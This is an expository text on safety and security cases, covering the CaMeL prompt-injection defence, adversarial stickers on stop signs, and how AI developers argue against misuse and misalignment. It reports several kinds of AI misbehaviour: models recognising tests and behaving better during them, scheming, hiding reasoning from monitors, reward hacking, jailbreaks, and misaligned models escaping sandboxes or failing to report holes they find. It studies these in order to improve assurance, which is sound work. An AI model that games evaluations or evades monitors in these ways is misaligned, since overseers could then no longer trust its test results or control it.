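In the designers' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL, while the same kind of agent without a defence completed 84%. The net loss is about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent could do. Part of this loss is built into the design, because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. A request such as "do whatever the email from my landlord asks" gives that model almost nothing to plan with, and the design is meant to prevent the agent from obeying instructions in an email.

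The interpreter resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want around learned components, but its task is easier than that of a guard in a car because software can record exactly where each value came from. A car maker can still apply the principle by treating every road sign as untrusted input. For example, the driving software could let a sign lower the car's speed but never raise it above the limit on the stored map. A sticker that turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign could still make the car miss the stop, but it could not make the car exceed the map's limit.

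### Security cases

A certificate covers one kind of change to one picture, and a design argument covers one route of attack. A security case, which has the same form as a safety case, uses such certificates and arguments to support a claim about the whole product. In a simple example from Mohamad and colleagues, the claim that a product is secure depends on two requirements, encrypting private data and controlling access, each with its test results. It also depends on an assumption that the developers have identified every security requirement. The tests don't check that assumption, and an attacker will look for any requirement the developers missed.

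Reusing a safety case can be misleading for the same reason. The invented argument for the stop-sign car assumes that the camera and the map fail independently, but an attacker does not choose signs at random. If a country has 500,000 stop signs and the map lacks one in 1,000, he can put his sticker on one of the 500 missing signs. At that junction, the safety claim depends entirely on the recogniser. The security case needs a different argument, perhaps that attackers cannot find out which signs are missing, or that the car slows down at every junction missing from its map.

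ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires car makers to write a security case. Mohamad and colleagues searched for research that could help them do so, and selected 51 papers from 8,440 search results. Many of these papers explain why security cases matter and when to use them, but the review found little concrete help with building a case and keeping it up to date, and little validation of the proposed methods. The search dates from January 2019. Since then, Fransson, Andersson and colleagues (2024) have evaluated one method, CASCADE, in a case study on medical devices, whose makers must also document security risks and how they address them.

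#### Recasting a standard as an argument

Writing out an argument can reveal gaps that a checklist hides. The Common Criteria define seven packages of requirements, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), of which EAL 7 is the most demanding. At EAL 5, the tests must reach every module of the product's security functions. Ankrum, who also helped to model the standard as an argument pattern, nevertheless found gaps in a system developed to EAL 5. We can't tell from one system how common such gaps are, but developing to a fairly high level doesn't rule them out.

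Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, examined the standard itself. Its users want to claim that a product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise the risk to assets. Graydon and Kelly recorded each requirement as a claim or a piece of evidence supporting that main claim, drew the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation and looked for weak steps. They found 173 issues and discarded the 52 that came from their own reconstruction of the argument. Of the remaining 121 issues, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanation, and most of the other 33 concerned vagueness.

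Several of the issues affect proofs. At EAL 7, developers must prove that the design matches a formal specification, but the standard did not require anyone to show that the proof was correct or that the proof-checking software was suitable. At the two highest levels, developers must also turn part of the security requirements into a formal model, but the standard required too little evidence that the model matched the requirements in meaning. From EAL 4 upwards, the program code that evaluators examine must be detailed enough to produce the product without further design decisions. A third issue is that this does not show that the product was actually produced from that code.

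Graydon and Kelly acknowledge that one researcher with no particular expertise in security did the work over several weeks. They left out the companion manual for evaluators, which may resolve some of the vagueness, and they know of no objective way to rank the issues. They also studied an edition older than the 2022 revision. The 121 issues are weaknesses in the standard's written requirements. Evaluators may have supplied some of the missing evidence anyway, so the number does not measure how many certified products were insecure.

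### Hardening that answers no named threat

One issue is the requirement that a product protect itself from tampering. Graydon and Kelly object that such protection is a matter of degree, while the standard states it as an absolute. They ask whether it is enough to bury a secret circuit under layers of silicon, given that researchers have shaved chips down layer by layer and photographed them. The answer depends on the attacker, which the requirement does not specify.

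Much everyday security work is like this. Engineers remove unused software, close network connections, give each program only the permissions it needs, and randomize the layout of memory so that intruders can't predict it. They call this general hardening, and they disagree about whether it belongs in a security case.

Some would leave out any security measure that doesn't address a specific threat. Graydon and Kelly think a security argument should ideally run from each threat through the objectives and requirements to the evidence, because reviewers can then concentrate on the greatest threats. A measure that addresses no specific threat doesn't fit in such an argument. Reviewers cannot tell how much of it is enough, and a long list of hardening measures may make a weak case look strong. Added protective software can also contain vulnerabilities.

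Those who would include hardening argue that nobody can list every threat. The assumption that the list is complete is usually the weakest part of a security case, and hardening is the part of the design that still helps when that assumption is false. For example, removing an unused program may prevent an attack that is invented years later.

The second position is stronger where engineers can say what a measure prevents, even if they cannot say who might attempt it or how. CaMeL's designers stated which actions no message can cause, without listing the messages an attacker might hide in an email, and reviewers can examine that claim. Shuffled memory makes an attack harder but does not rule out any result, so it supports no such claim. It can count as evidence of the effort an attacker needs if testers measure how much it adds.

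The car's maker might run the sign recogniser on a computer that cannot send commands to the steering. The maker could then claim that an intruder who takes over the recogniser cannot turn the wheel. To test this claim, the maker can give testers full control of the recogniser, without requiring them to break in first, and ask them to try to steer the car.

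## How developers of general-purpose models assure against misuse and misalignment

Much of the assurance work on general-purpose models concerns misuse by people and misalignment of the model itself. A large language model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs, so its developer can't foresee every use, whereas the maker of a stop-sign recogniser, which has one task, can list most of the ways it might cause a crash. A large language model may also detect that it is being tested.

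### Where developers place the intent

Google DeepMind groups the dangers by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that the dangers in each group can share defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that defences against hostile people differ from defences against a hostile model.

| Area | What happens | Who has bad intent | Example |
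|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the model to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The model knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The model | The model gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | The model causes harm without knowing it | Nobody | An agent overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance |
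| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Nobody in particular | Competing developers all cut back on safety work |

This scheme attributes intent to a model, unlike those of Avižienis and colleagues and Siva Kumar and colleagues. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" very broadly, so a model can be misaligned without having a secret plan. The definition covers a model that acts on a bias it has learned as a kind of instinct, and one that training has taught to believe a harmful action is good.

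The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions. Malicious use covers only people's bad intent, so a model that works against its developer counts as a malfunction, as does a model that gets a sum wrong. An engineer would want to separate these two malfunctions, because the first model may adapt to the tests. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with mistakes, and consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment.

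"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), which overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, which would combine misalignment with misuse. Stickers that make a car misread a stop sign are hard to place in any area, because the person who puts them up is not the car's user and the recogniser does not detect its error.

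### Claiming that the model cannot help

A developer can argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case, and its main evidence is a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests usually run on a computer, but making a biological virus also requires laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory work in a randomised trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building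 a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, this interval corresponds to a rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

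Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, and 68.8% of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

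Models helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about 3.4 times as high as without them. On one benchmark of long answers about viruses, novices did no better with models than without. If a model does badly on such tests despite serious attempts to get the best out of it, its developer has fairly good evidence of inability. If it does well, the developer cannot yet tell how much it would help in a laboratory.

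Developers have to renew an inability claim for each new model. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. Later models may help more, and users may learn to get more out of them. The trial also measured how often ordinary participants succeeded within eight weeks, but a developer has to consider the few people who would keep trying for a year.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic makes the inability claim for only one of two classes of chemical and biological danger. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known weapons, and therefore has to rely on safeguards against that danger. It says the model does not have CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new weapons, because weaknesses it had already found in an earlier model still limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

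### Claiming that the safeguards hold

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make such an argument for an imaginary developer. They consider novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and would need at least two weeks to attempt large-scale harm. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and separate classifiers block dangerous questions and answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the models every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks.

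The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold. It depends on three smaller claims: that the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route, that the safeguards keep this risk low enough, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. Most of the work goes into the second claim.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
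2. A red team tries to get useful answers. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds this time to the results.
4. The developer enters the total delay into a model of how many novices would give up.

Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful attempt, *T* the time that a novice is willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the probability of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is

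risk = *a* × *D* × E[*p*(*T*)]

Uplift is the difference between this risk with the assistant and without it. Safeguards reduce uplift by delaying progress. If a novice needs *r* requests and could make *Q* of them a day without safeguards, work that would have taken *r*/*Q* days now takes *r*/*Q* days plus the time spent on evasion. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip. Safeguards that caused any delay would then give negative uplift.)

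As an invented example, suppose that 20 novices try each year and that 5% of those who persist long enough to finish succeed.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Assistant after a universal jailbreak | 45 | 27% | 0.27 |

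The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.29 successes a year to 0.03. A universal jailbreak, a simple trick that works on any request, raises it to 0.26. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In a simulation with example figures, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. A month would be too long if a novice could cause the harm within days, and they leave such cases open.

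Shah and colleagues say that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues' model relates the two, but the red team supplies only the delay. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long novices would persist. In the invented example, if 12% of novices, rather than 4%, would persist for 120 days, the same red-team results would give an uplift with safeguards of 0.11, nearly four times as high. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model.

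The argument also needs a red team that is more skilled at evading safeguards than the novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire people who have a record of evading safeguards and no financial stake in the developer, and pay them well for success. Shah and colleagues suggest telling the team exactly how the defences work, or weakening the defences during the test, to compensate for an attacker putting in more effort than the team.

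A case about misuse also has to assume something about misalignment, namely that the assistant behaves in the tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues support this premise partly by arguing that a misaligned model's goals would be unlikely to include helping novices cause this kind of harm. They also argued in 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

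### Tests that the model can recognise

A language model may detect clues that a task is artificial, and may behave better because of them. Researchers call the ability to detect such clues evaluation awareness. A stop-sign recogniser, by contrast, handles a picture the same way whether it comes from a test set or from the road.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *h* of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a share *g* of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then measure

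misbehaviour rate = (1 − *g*) × *h*

If the model recognises 90% of its tests and testers see misbehaviour in 0.5% of all tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 0.5% more precisely but would not help estimate *g*.

This makes an improvement in test results hard to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a training method from that work that could reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The method may have made the models more honest, but a similar fall could occur if the models had become better at recognising tests. For example, a model with an *h* of 12.5% would misbehave in 10% of tests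 if it recognised a fifth of them, and in 1% if it recognised 92%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure awareness before and after the training, or vary how artificial the tests look.

Running many different tests may not help either. Kaur considers a model that works out that it is being evaluated and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. All the results then depend on that strategy, so together they cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no later step can restore information that an earlier step has removed.

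Suppose that an unsafe model would fail each of 50 tests with a probability of 20% if it did not recognise them as tests. It would then pass all 50 only about once in 70,000 times. But if half of all unsafe models realise at the start that they are being tested and behave well throughout, at least half of them will pass everything. If acceptable models always pass, a clean record then only halves the odds that the model is unsafe, and another 5,000 tests would add almost nothing. The 50 tests would be far more informative if an unsafe model had to recognise each one separately. If it did so half the time, it would pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Kaur has not measured how often models adopt a single strategy for all the tests, so this limit on what a clean record can show depends on the assumption that half of unsafe models do.

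Developers now treat evaluation awareness as a practical problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines OpenAI published in September recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines also recommend that the automated graders used in training not see a model's written reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, and monitors could no longer rely on its written reasoning.

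Tests can miss failures even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

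### What Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026

The Opus 5.5 system card, published on 22 September 2026, supports its claims about capabilities and safeguards mainly with tests. For example, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in the released product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so the claim about misuse depends heavily on those safeguards.

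Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, in which Opus 5.5 scored best of any model so far. The company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and says that its alignment testing still has limits. The scores show that Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models on the audit, but the risk from misalignment also depends on how the model behaves outside the audit.

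For that risk, the system card refers to the August Risk Report, where Anthropic argues from eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim.

| Ground | Anthropic's conclusion from it |
|---|---|
| Experience with the company's earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
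| The particular training processes behind these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Several moderate grounds can support a stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. If each one divided the odds of hidden misalignment by three, four independent grounds would divide them by 81. But if earlier models also recognised their tests, evidence from experience with those models could have the same weakness as the current assessment, and the combined reduction would be smaller. Other claims in the report concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned, and one concerns deliberately engineered misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and is not an independent reviewer of whether Claude is safe.

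Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. In an earlier system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Outside testing provides only part of this assurance. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR says its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

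OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning rather than a finished model. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers to avoid reinforcing reward hacking, to attack their own sandboxes (closed environments for running models) to find weaknesses, and to keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions. A monitoring system should automatically pause a training run before it leads to harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

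By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and does not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It learned to work this way partly from the Hugging Face incident, which also showed that sandboxes alone were not enough. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as more people gain access to a model.

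OpenAI tests the sandbox's isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This makes the attackers about as capable as the models the sandbox has to contain. But a misaligned model might not report a hole it finds, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of isolation if the attacking models might be misaligned too.

The main claims rest on different mixtures of tests and argument.

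| Claim | Contribution of tests | Contribution of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities | Results of capability tests | Why the remaining weaknesses rule out serious help |
| Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards hold | Searches for jailbreaks | Why attackers would not do much better |
| Catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models through misalignment is unlikely | Alignment assessment | Experience, training history and limits on possible harm |
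| OpenAI's training runs stay isolated | Attacks by its own models | How the layers of isolation restrict a model |

### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name but little of the method. These researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

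Feakins and colleagues say that a typical safety case for advanced AI starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it. The main omission is the rest of the system's life. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A comparable argument for a language model would cover what the developer left out of the training data, how it chose the training method, what it tested before release, and how it watches for problems until it withdraws the model.

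They also find mistakes in how existing cases use safety-case notation. In one, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They object to the focus on catastrophe as well. If a hazard counts only when it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, it is unclear when the analysis should include a badly specified goal, which may cause smaller harms first.

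The criticism partly fits the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues. The developer it describes continues testing after release and has a plan for responding to failures, but the case takes the trained model as given. The later company documents go somewhat further. Anthropic cites its training processes as one reason for its conclusion, and OpenAI's guidelines deal with training directly.

A defender of the current approach can reply that knowing how an AI system was developed is less informative than knowing how an engine was developed. Engineers can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will behave, but a developer can't calculate what a language model will do from a list of its training data, and so has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with such systems.

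Some AI researchers have rejected safety cases for other reasons. Greenblatt thinks that the format harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers could stop testing once they have one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues discuss both objections and answer that developers gather evidence for a proper safety case throughout development, and that safety engineers keep evaluating a system after its release.

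Their own proposal starts with a list of hazards. For each one, the developer removes the hazard if possible, reduces the risk if not, and records who accepts the remaining risk. They sketch an argument about two hazards, deceptive misalignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and divide the controls for each into those used during development, during deployment and afterwards. In a smaller example, a developer can't remove all the dangerous information from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback and then adds another form of safety training. They don't estimate how much either step reduces the risk, and a developer would need such estimates to decide whether the result was safe enough.

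The proposal is also hard to apply to extinction. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the resulting risk infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an organisation stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the developer could never stop. A developer can avoid this by giving the harm a finite value, as Clymer and colleagues do with *D* in their model, but would then have to defend that value to the people who bear the risk.

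## Choosing and combining methods for one system

The maker of the stop-sign car has a limited budget for showing that the car stops at signs partly covered in snow and at signs with misleading stickers. To divide the budget between tests and arguments, the maker has to consider how rare failures must be, whether the source of the failures adapts, whether engineers can state the required property exactly, how well the engineers understand the design, and how often they change it.

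| Consideration | Accidents, such as snow | Attacks, such as stickers |
|---|---|---|
| How rare must failures be? | Test alone down to about one in 10,000; below that, add an argument about the design | Ordinary driving gives no rate; measure attackers' effort, and use a proof or a design limit if even one success is unacceptable |
| Does the source adapt? | Usually not, so a test result holds while conditions stay the same | Yes, so hire new attackers regularly and prefer arguments that hold whatever the attacker tries |
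| Can engineers state the property exactly? | If so, prove it or check it while the car drives; if not, test on representative examples | If so, use a certificate or an enforced rule; if not, run attack exercises against a stated threat model |
| Do engineers understand the design? | If so, they need less testing; if not, test more and add a guard | If so, argue which routes of attack are closed; if not, assume that the part can be fooled and limit what it can do |
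| How often does the system change? | Rarely: run long tests; often: run short automatic tests and keep strong claims for the stable parts | Every change may open a weakness, so attack the changed parts again |

### Cost, coverage and strength of claim

The best way to start choosing methods is to ask whether the cause of a fault can adapt to the system. Snow can't, so ten times as many failure-free approaches to road signs in winter support a failure rate ten times lower for snow. They add almost nothing to the evidence about stickers, because an attacker can change the stickers until the system fails. To strengthen that evidence, the maker has to hire more attackers to test the system.

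Tests must run much longer to support claims about rarer failures. A claim that a car misses no more than one stop sign in 10,000 requires 30,000 approaches without a miss, which takes 100 days if a test car passes 300 stop signs a day. A claim of one in ten million requires 30 million approaches, or about 274 years. An argument mainly takes skilled engineers' time, and the amount depends more on the design's complexity than on the target failure rate. An argument can support a much stronger claim than any test of practical length, but one false assumption can invalidate it.

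Tests and arguments also cover different cases. A winter of test driving covers far fewer cases than a proof, but it may include some that nobody thought to list. When engineers can't state a property exactly, such as that the car finds every stop sign, they can often use a weaker one that they can. For example, checking that the car never exceeds the map's speed limit only requires comparing two numbers, so an ordinary program can enforce that rule.

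Bloomfield and Rushby relate three strategies for making a system dependable to how well engineers understand its design. Fault avoidance means building a component without faults. They rule it out as the main strategy for machine learning because engineers don't understand learned components well enough. Fault tolerance means catching errors before they cause a failure. It works with poorly understood components, but only if the requirements are definite enough for engineers to recognise an error. Engineers already guard off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin this way in critical systems, so guarding a learned component is close to an older practice. Resilience means recovering after a failure. It suits new technology if people can accept some failures and learn from them, but not if the harm would be irreversible.

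Developers who retrain the recogniser every month can't run a 100-day test on each version, yet showing a very low failure rate requires even longer tests or a strong argument. The maker can split the system and make its strongest claims about parts that rarely change, such as the program that enforces the map's speed limits. For the recogniser, it claims only one miss in 1,000, which a single car can retest in ten days.

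### A camera and a map

Suppose the recogniser misses one stop sign in 10,000 and the stored map lacks one in 1,000. The car stops if either indicates a sign, so it drives through only when both fail:

P(both fail) = P(map lacks the sign) × P(camera misses it, given that the map lacks it)

If accidental failures are independent, the camera is no more likely to miss an unmapped sign than any other. The camera and the map would then both miss 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ of signs, or one in ten million.

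Testing the camera and the map separately takes about 30,000 approaches and a survey of 3,000 signs, instead of the 30 million approaches needed to test the whole car. But neither test shows whether the camera and the map fail independently, and new signs at roadworks may be hard for the camera to recognize as well as missing from the map.

An easier test, based on the formula, avoids the assumption. The map makes up for the camera's misses at every sign it lists, so the camera only needs to be tested on unmapped signs. The maker could ask road authorities where they have recently put up stop signs, select 300 that are not yet on the map, and drive the car up to each. If the camera finds them all, the maker can claim that the camera misses fewer than one unmapped sign in 100. Together with a clean survey of the map, this supports a miss rate of one in 100,000 for the whole car.

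The confidence is still 95%. If the true rate were above one in 100,000, the camera or the map would be worse than its own bound, and the chance of seeing no failures in either test would be at most 5%. The claim is a hundred times weaker than 10⁻⁷, but the maker can support it with 3,300 trials. The claim still requires a fair sample of unmapped signs and a map that works wherever it has an entry.

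#### Both at once

The figure of 10⁻⁷ does not apply to attacks. An attacker can choose a sign that the map lacks, or delete one from the map, and then put a sticker on the sign. If the sticker works, both probabilities in the formula are close to 1 at that junction. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same point about attacks in general in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. An attacker who controls the conditions that trigger a failure may cause it every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

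Suppose a country has 500,000 stop signs and ten of the maker's cars pass each one every day, or five million approaches a day. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per approach, accidental failures would make these cars run one stop sign every two days. An attacker who defeats the camera and the map at a single junction makes ten cars a day run the stop sign there, twenty times as many as accidental failures would cause in the whole country.

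Redundancy still makes an attack harder, but the efforts needed to defeat each part add up instead of multiplying. If designing a sticker takes 30 days and breaking into the map company's server takes 60, the attacker needs 90 days. If the car downloads its recogniser from the same server, the attacker can corrupt both with one break-in and doesn't need a sticker. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. To argue for independence under attack, the maker would have to show that the camera and the map depend on different servers, keys and staff.

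A second source of information can help an attacker who wants cars to brake on a fast road. The car stops if either source indicates a stop sign, so this attacker has to fool only one. The maker could require both to agree, but the car would then run every stop sign that either source missed, about 11 in 10,000 without any attacker. As a compromise, the car could slow down gently when the sources disagree.

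The maker might settle on the following claims and methods.

| Claim | Method | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The map lacks fewer than one stop sign in 1,000 | Survey of 3,000 randomly chosen signs | A rate of accidental omissions, while the map stays as accurate |
| The camera misses fewer than one unmapped sign in 100 | Approaches to 300 different unmapped signs | A rate of accidental misses for this version of the recogniser |
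| No one person can delete a sign from the map | Argument that every deletion needs two people's keys; testers with one key try to delete a sign | A limit on one route of attack, while the keys stay secret |
| Designing a hand-sized sticker that hides a sign takes more than a month | Three separate attack teams | An estimate of effort, which may be too high |
| A fooled camera cannot make the car exceed the map's speed limit | Proof about the program that enforces the limit | A limit that holds for every sticker, if the map is right |

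An attacker who needs two months to design a sticker can still use it on an unmapped stop sign, and none of these measures would keep the car from driving through. The maker could make the car slow down at every junction where the map does not say who has priority. If the maker considers that too inconvenient for drivers, it has to state in the security case that it accepts the risk.

### When safety and security measures conflict

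Training a recogniser to resist attacks can make it worse at recognising ordinary signs, and the classifiers in the 2026 verification competition still had this problem. Qi and colleagues also cite 2022 research in which models hardened against attacks performed worse under natural changes in their surroundings.

The maker can estimate when hardening is worthwhile. Suppose it raises the camera's ordinary miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and lowers the success rate of stickers from 90% to 30%. If *s* is the share of approaches to signs with stickers, hardening prevents more misses than it causes when

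0.6 × *s* > 0.0009 × (1 − *s*)

This requires *s* to be above about 0.0015, or one approach in 670. Stickers on real roads are presumably much rarer, so by this calculation the maker should leave the recogniser as it is and spend the money on the map. But *s* may rise after somebody publishes a sticker design, and an attacker may choose the junctions where a missed sign would do the most harm.

Conversely, Qi and colleagues warn that teams that think only about determined attackers may neglect an easy measure because an attacker can get around it, even though it reduces accidents. One such measure is training on pictures with plain patches over part of the sign. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a measure separately with and without an adversary.

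#### Openness and secrecy

Reviewers can find mistakes in a safety case only if they can read it, but an attacker could also use what it reveals. A thorough case for the stop-sign car would mention that covering the top of the octagon hides the sign from the car, and might list the signs missing from the map. Lin and colleagues note that transparency helps people debug and trust a model but may also reveal its vulnerabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues add that details of the project and its software tools could help an attacker get in.

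Governments have had the same difficulty with nuclear technology. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found nuclear safety techniques easier to share with other countries than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

The car maker could show everything to independent reviewers under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the claims and the kinds of evidence. It can also rely on fewer secrets. Alice's message authentication code stays secure even if Eve knows the rule for computing it. Likewise, a rule that two people must approve each deletion from the map can still work after it is published, whereas a claim that depends on nobody knowing where the unmapped signs are fails once their locations are published.

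#### Patches and old evidence

Engineers want to close a security hole within days, but a changed recogniser needs new evidence. Retesting a claim of one miss in 10,000 would take one test car 100 days. Attackers can keep using the hole while the maker waits for the results, but releasing the fix sooner may put an undetected fault in every car.

In the example with five million approaches a day, a hurried patch that made the camera ten times worse would raise accidental failures from one every two days to five a day. The attack at a single junction causes ten failures a day, so the patch would still be worth installing if it stopped that attack. The patch would be less worthwhile if it also introduced errors on unmapped signs in particular, because the map could not make up for them.

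The maker can prepare for this by deciding which evidence each kind of patch affects. A new key for the map server leaves the camera tests valid, while retraining the recogniser does not. After an urgent retraining, the car could drive more slowly near junctions until the new tests are complete. Bloomfield and colleagues add that existing protections weaken as attackers become more capable, which may shorten the useful life of equipment even if it has not changed.

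Security measures can also make a safety function unavailable. Suppose the car rejects any map whose digital signature has expired. This prevents an attacker from supplying an old map without the latest signs, but after a failed update the car may have no map. Safety engineers would probably prefer an old map to none. The safety and security teams could agree that the car keeps using the old map to find stop signs but drives more slowly.

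### One case or two

A maker can write one assurance case for both safety and security, or a separate case for each. Separate cases let specialists use their own methods and give each regulator the document it requires. But a car's safety case may assume that the car always has a map while the security team designs a rule for rejecting the map, and neither case has to mention the conflict.

SafSec is an early method for making a joint safety and security case. The British company Praxis developed it for the Ministry of Defence in the 2000s to combine the safety certification and security accreditation of modular aircraft electronics. Engineers identify safety and security losses and, where they can, use the same evidence for both certification and accreditation.

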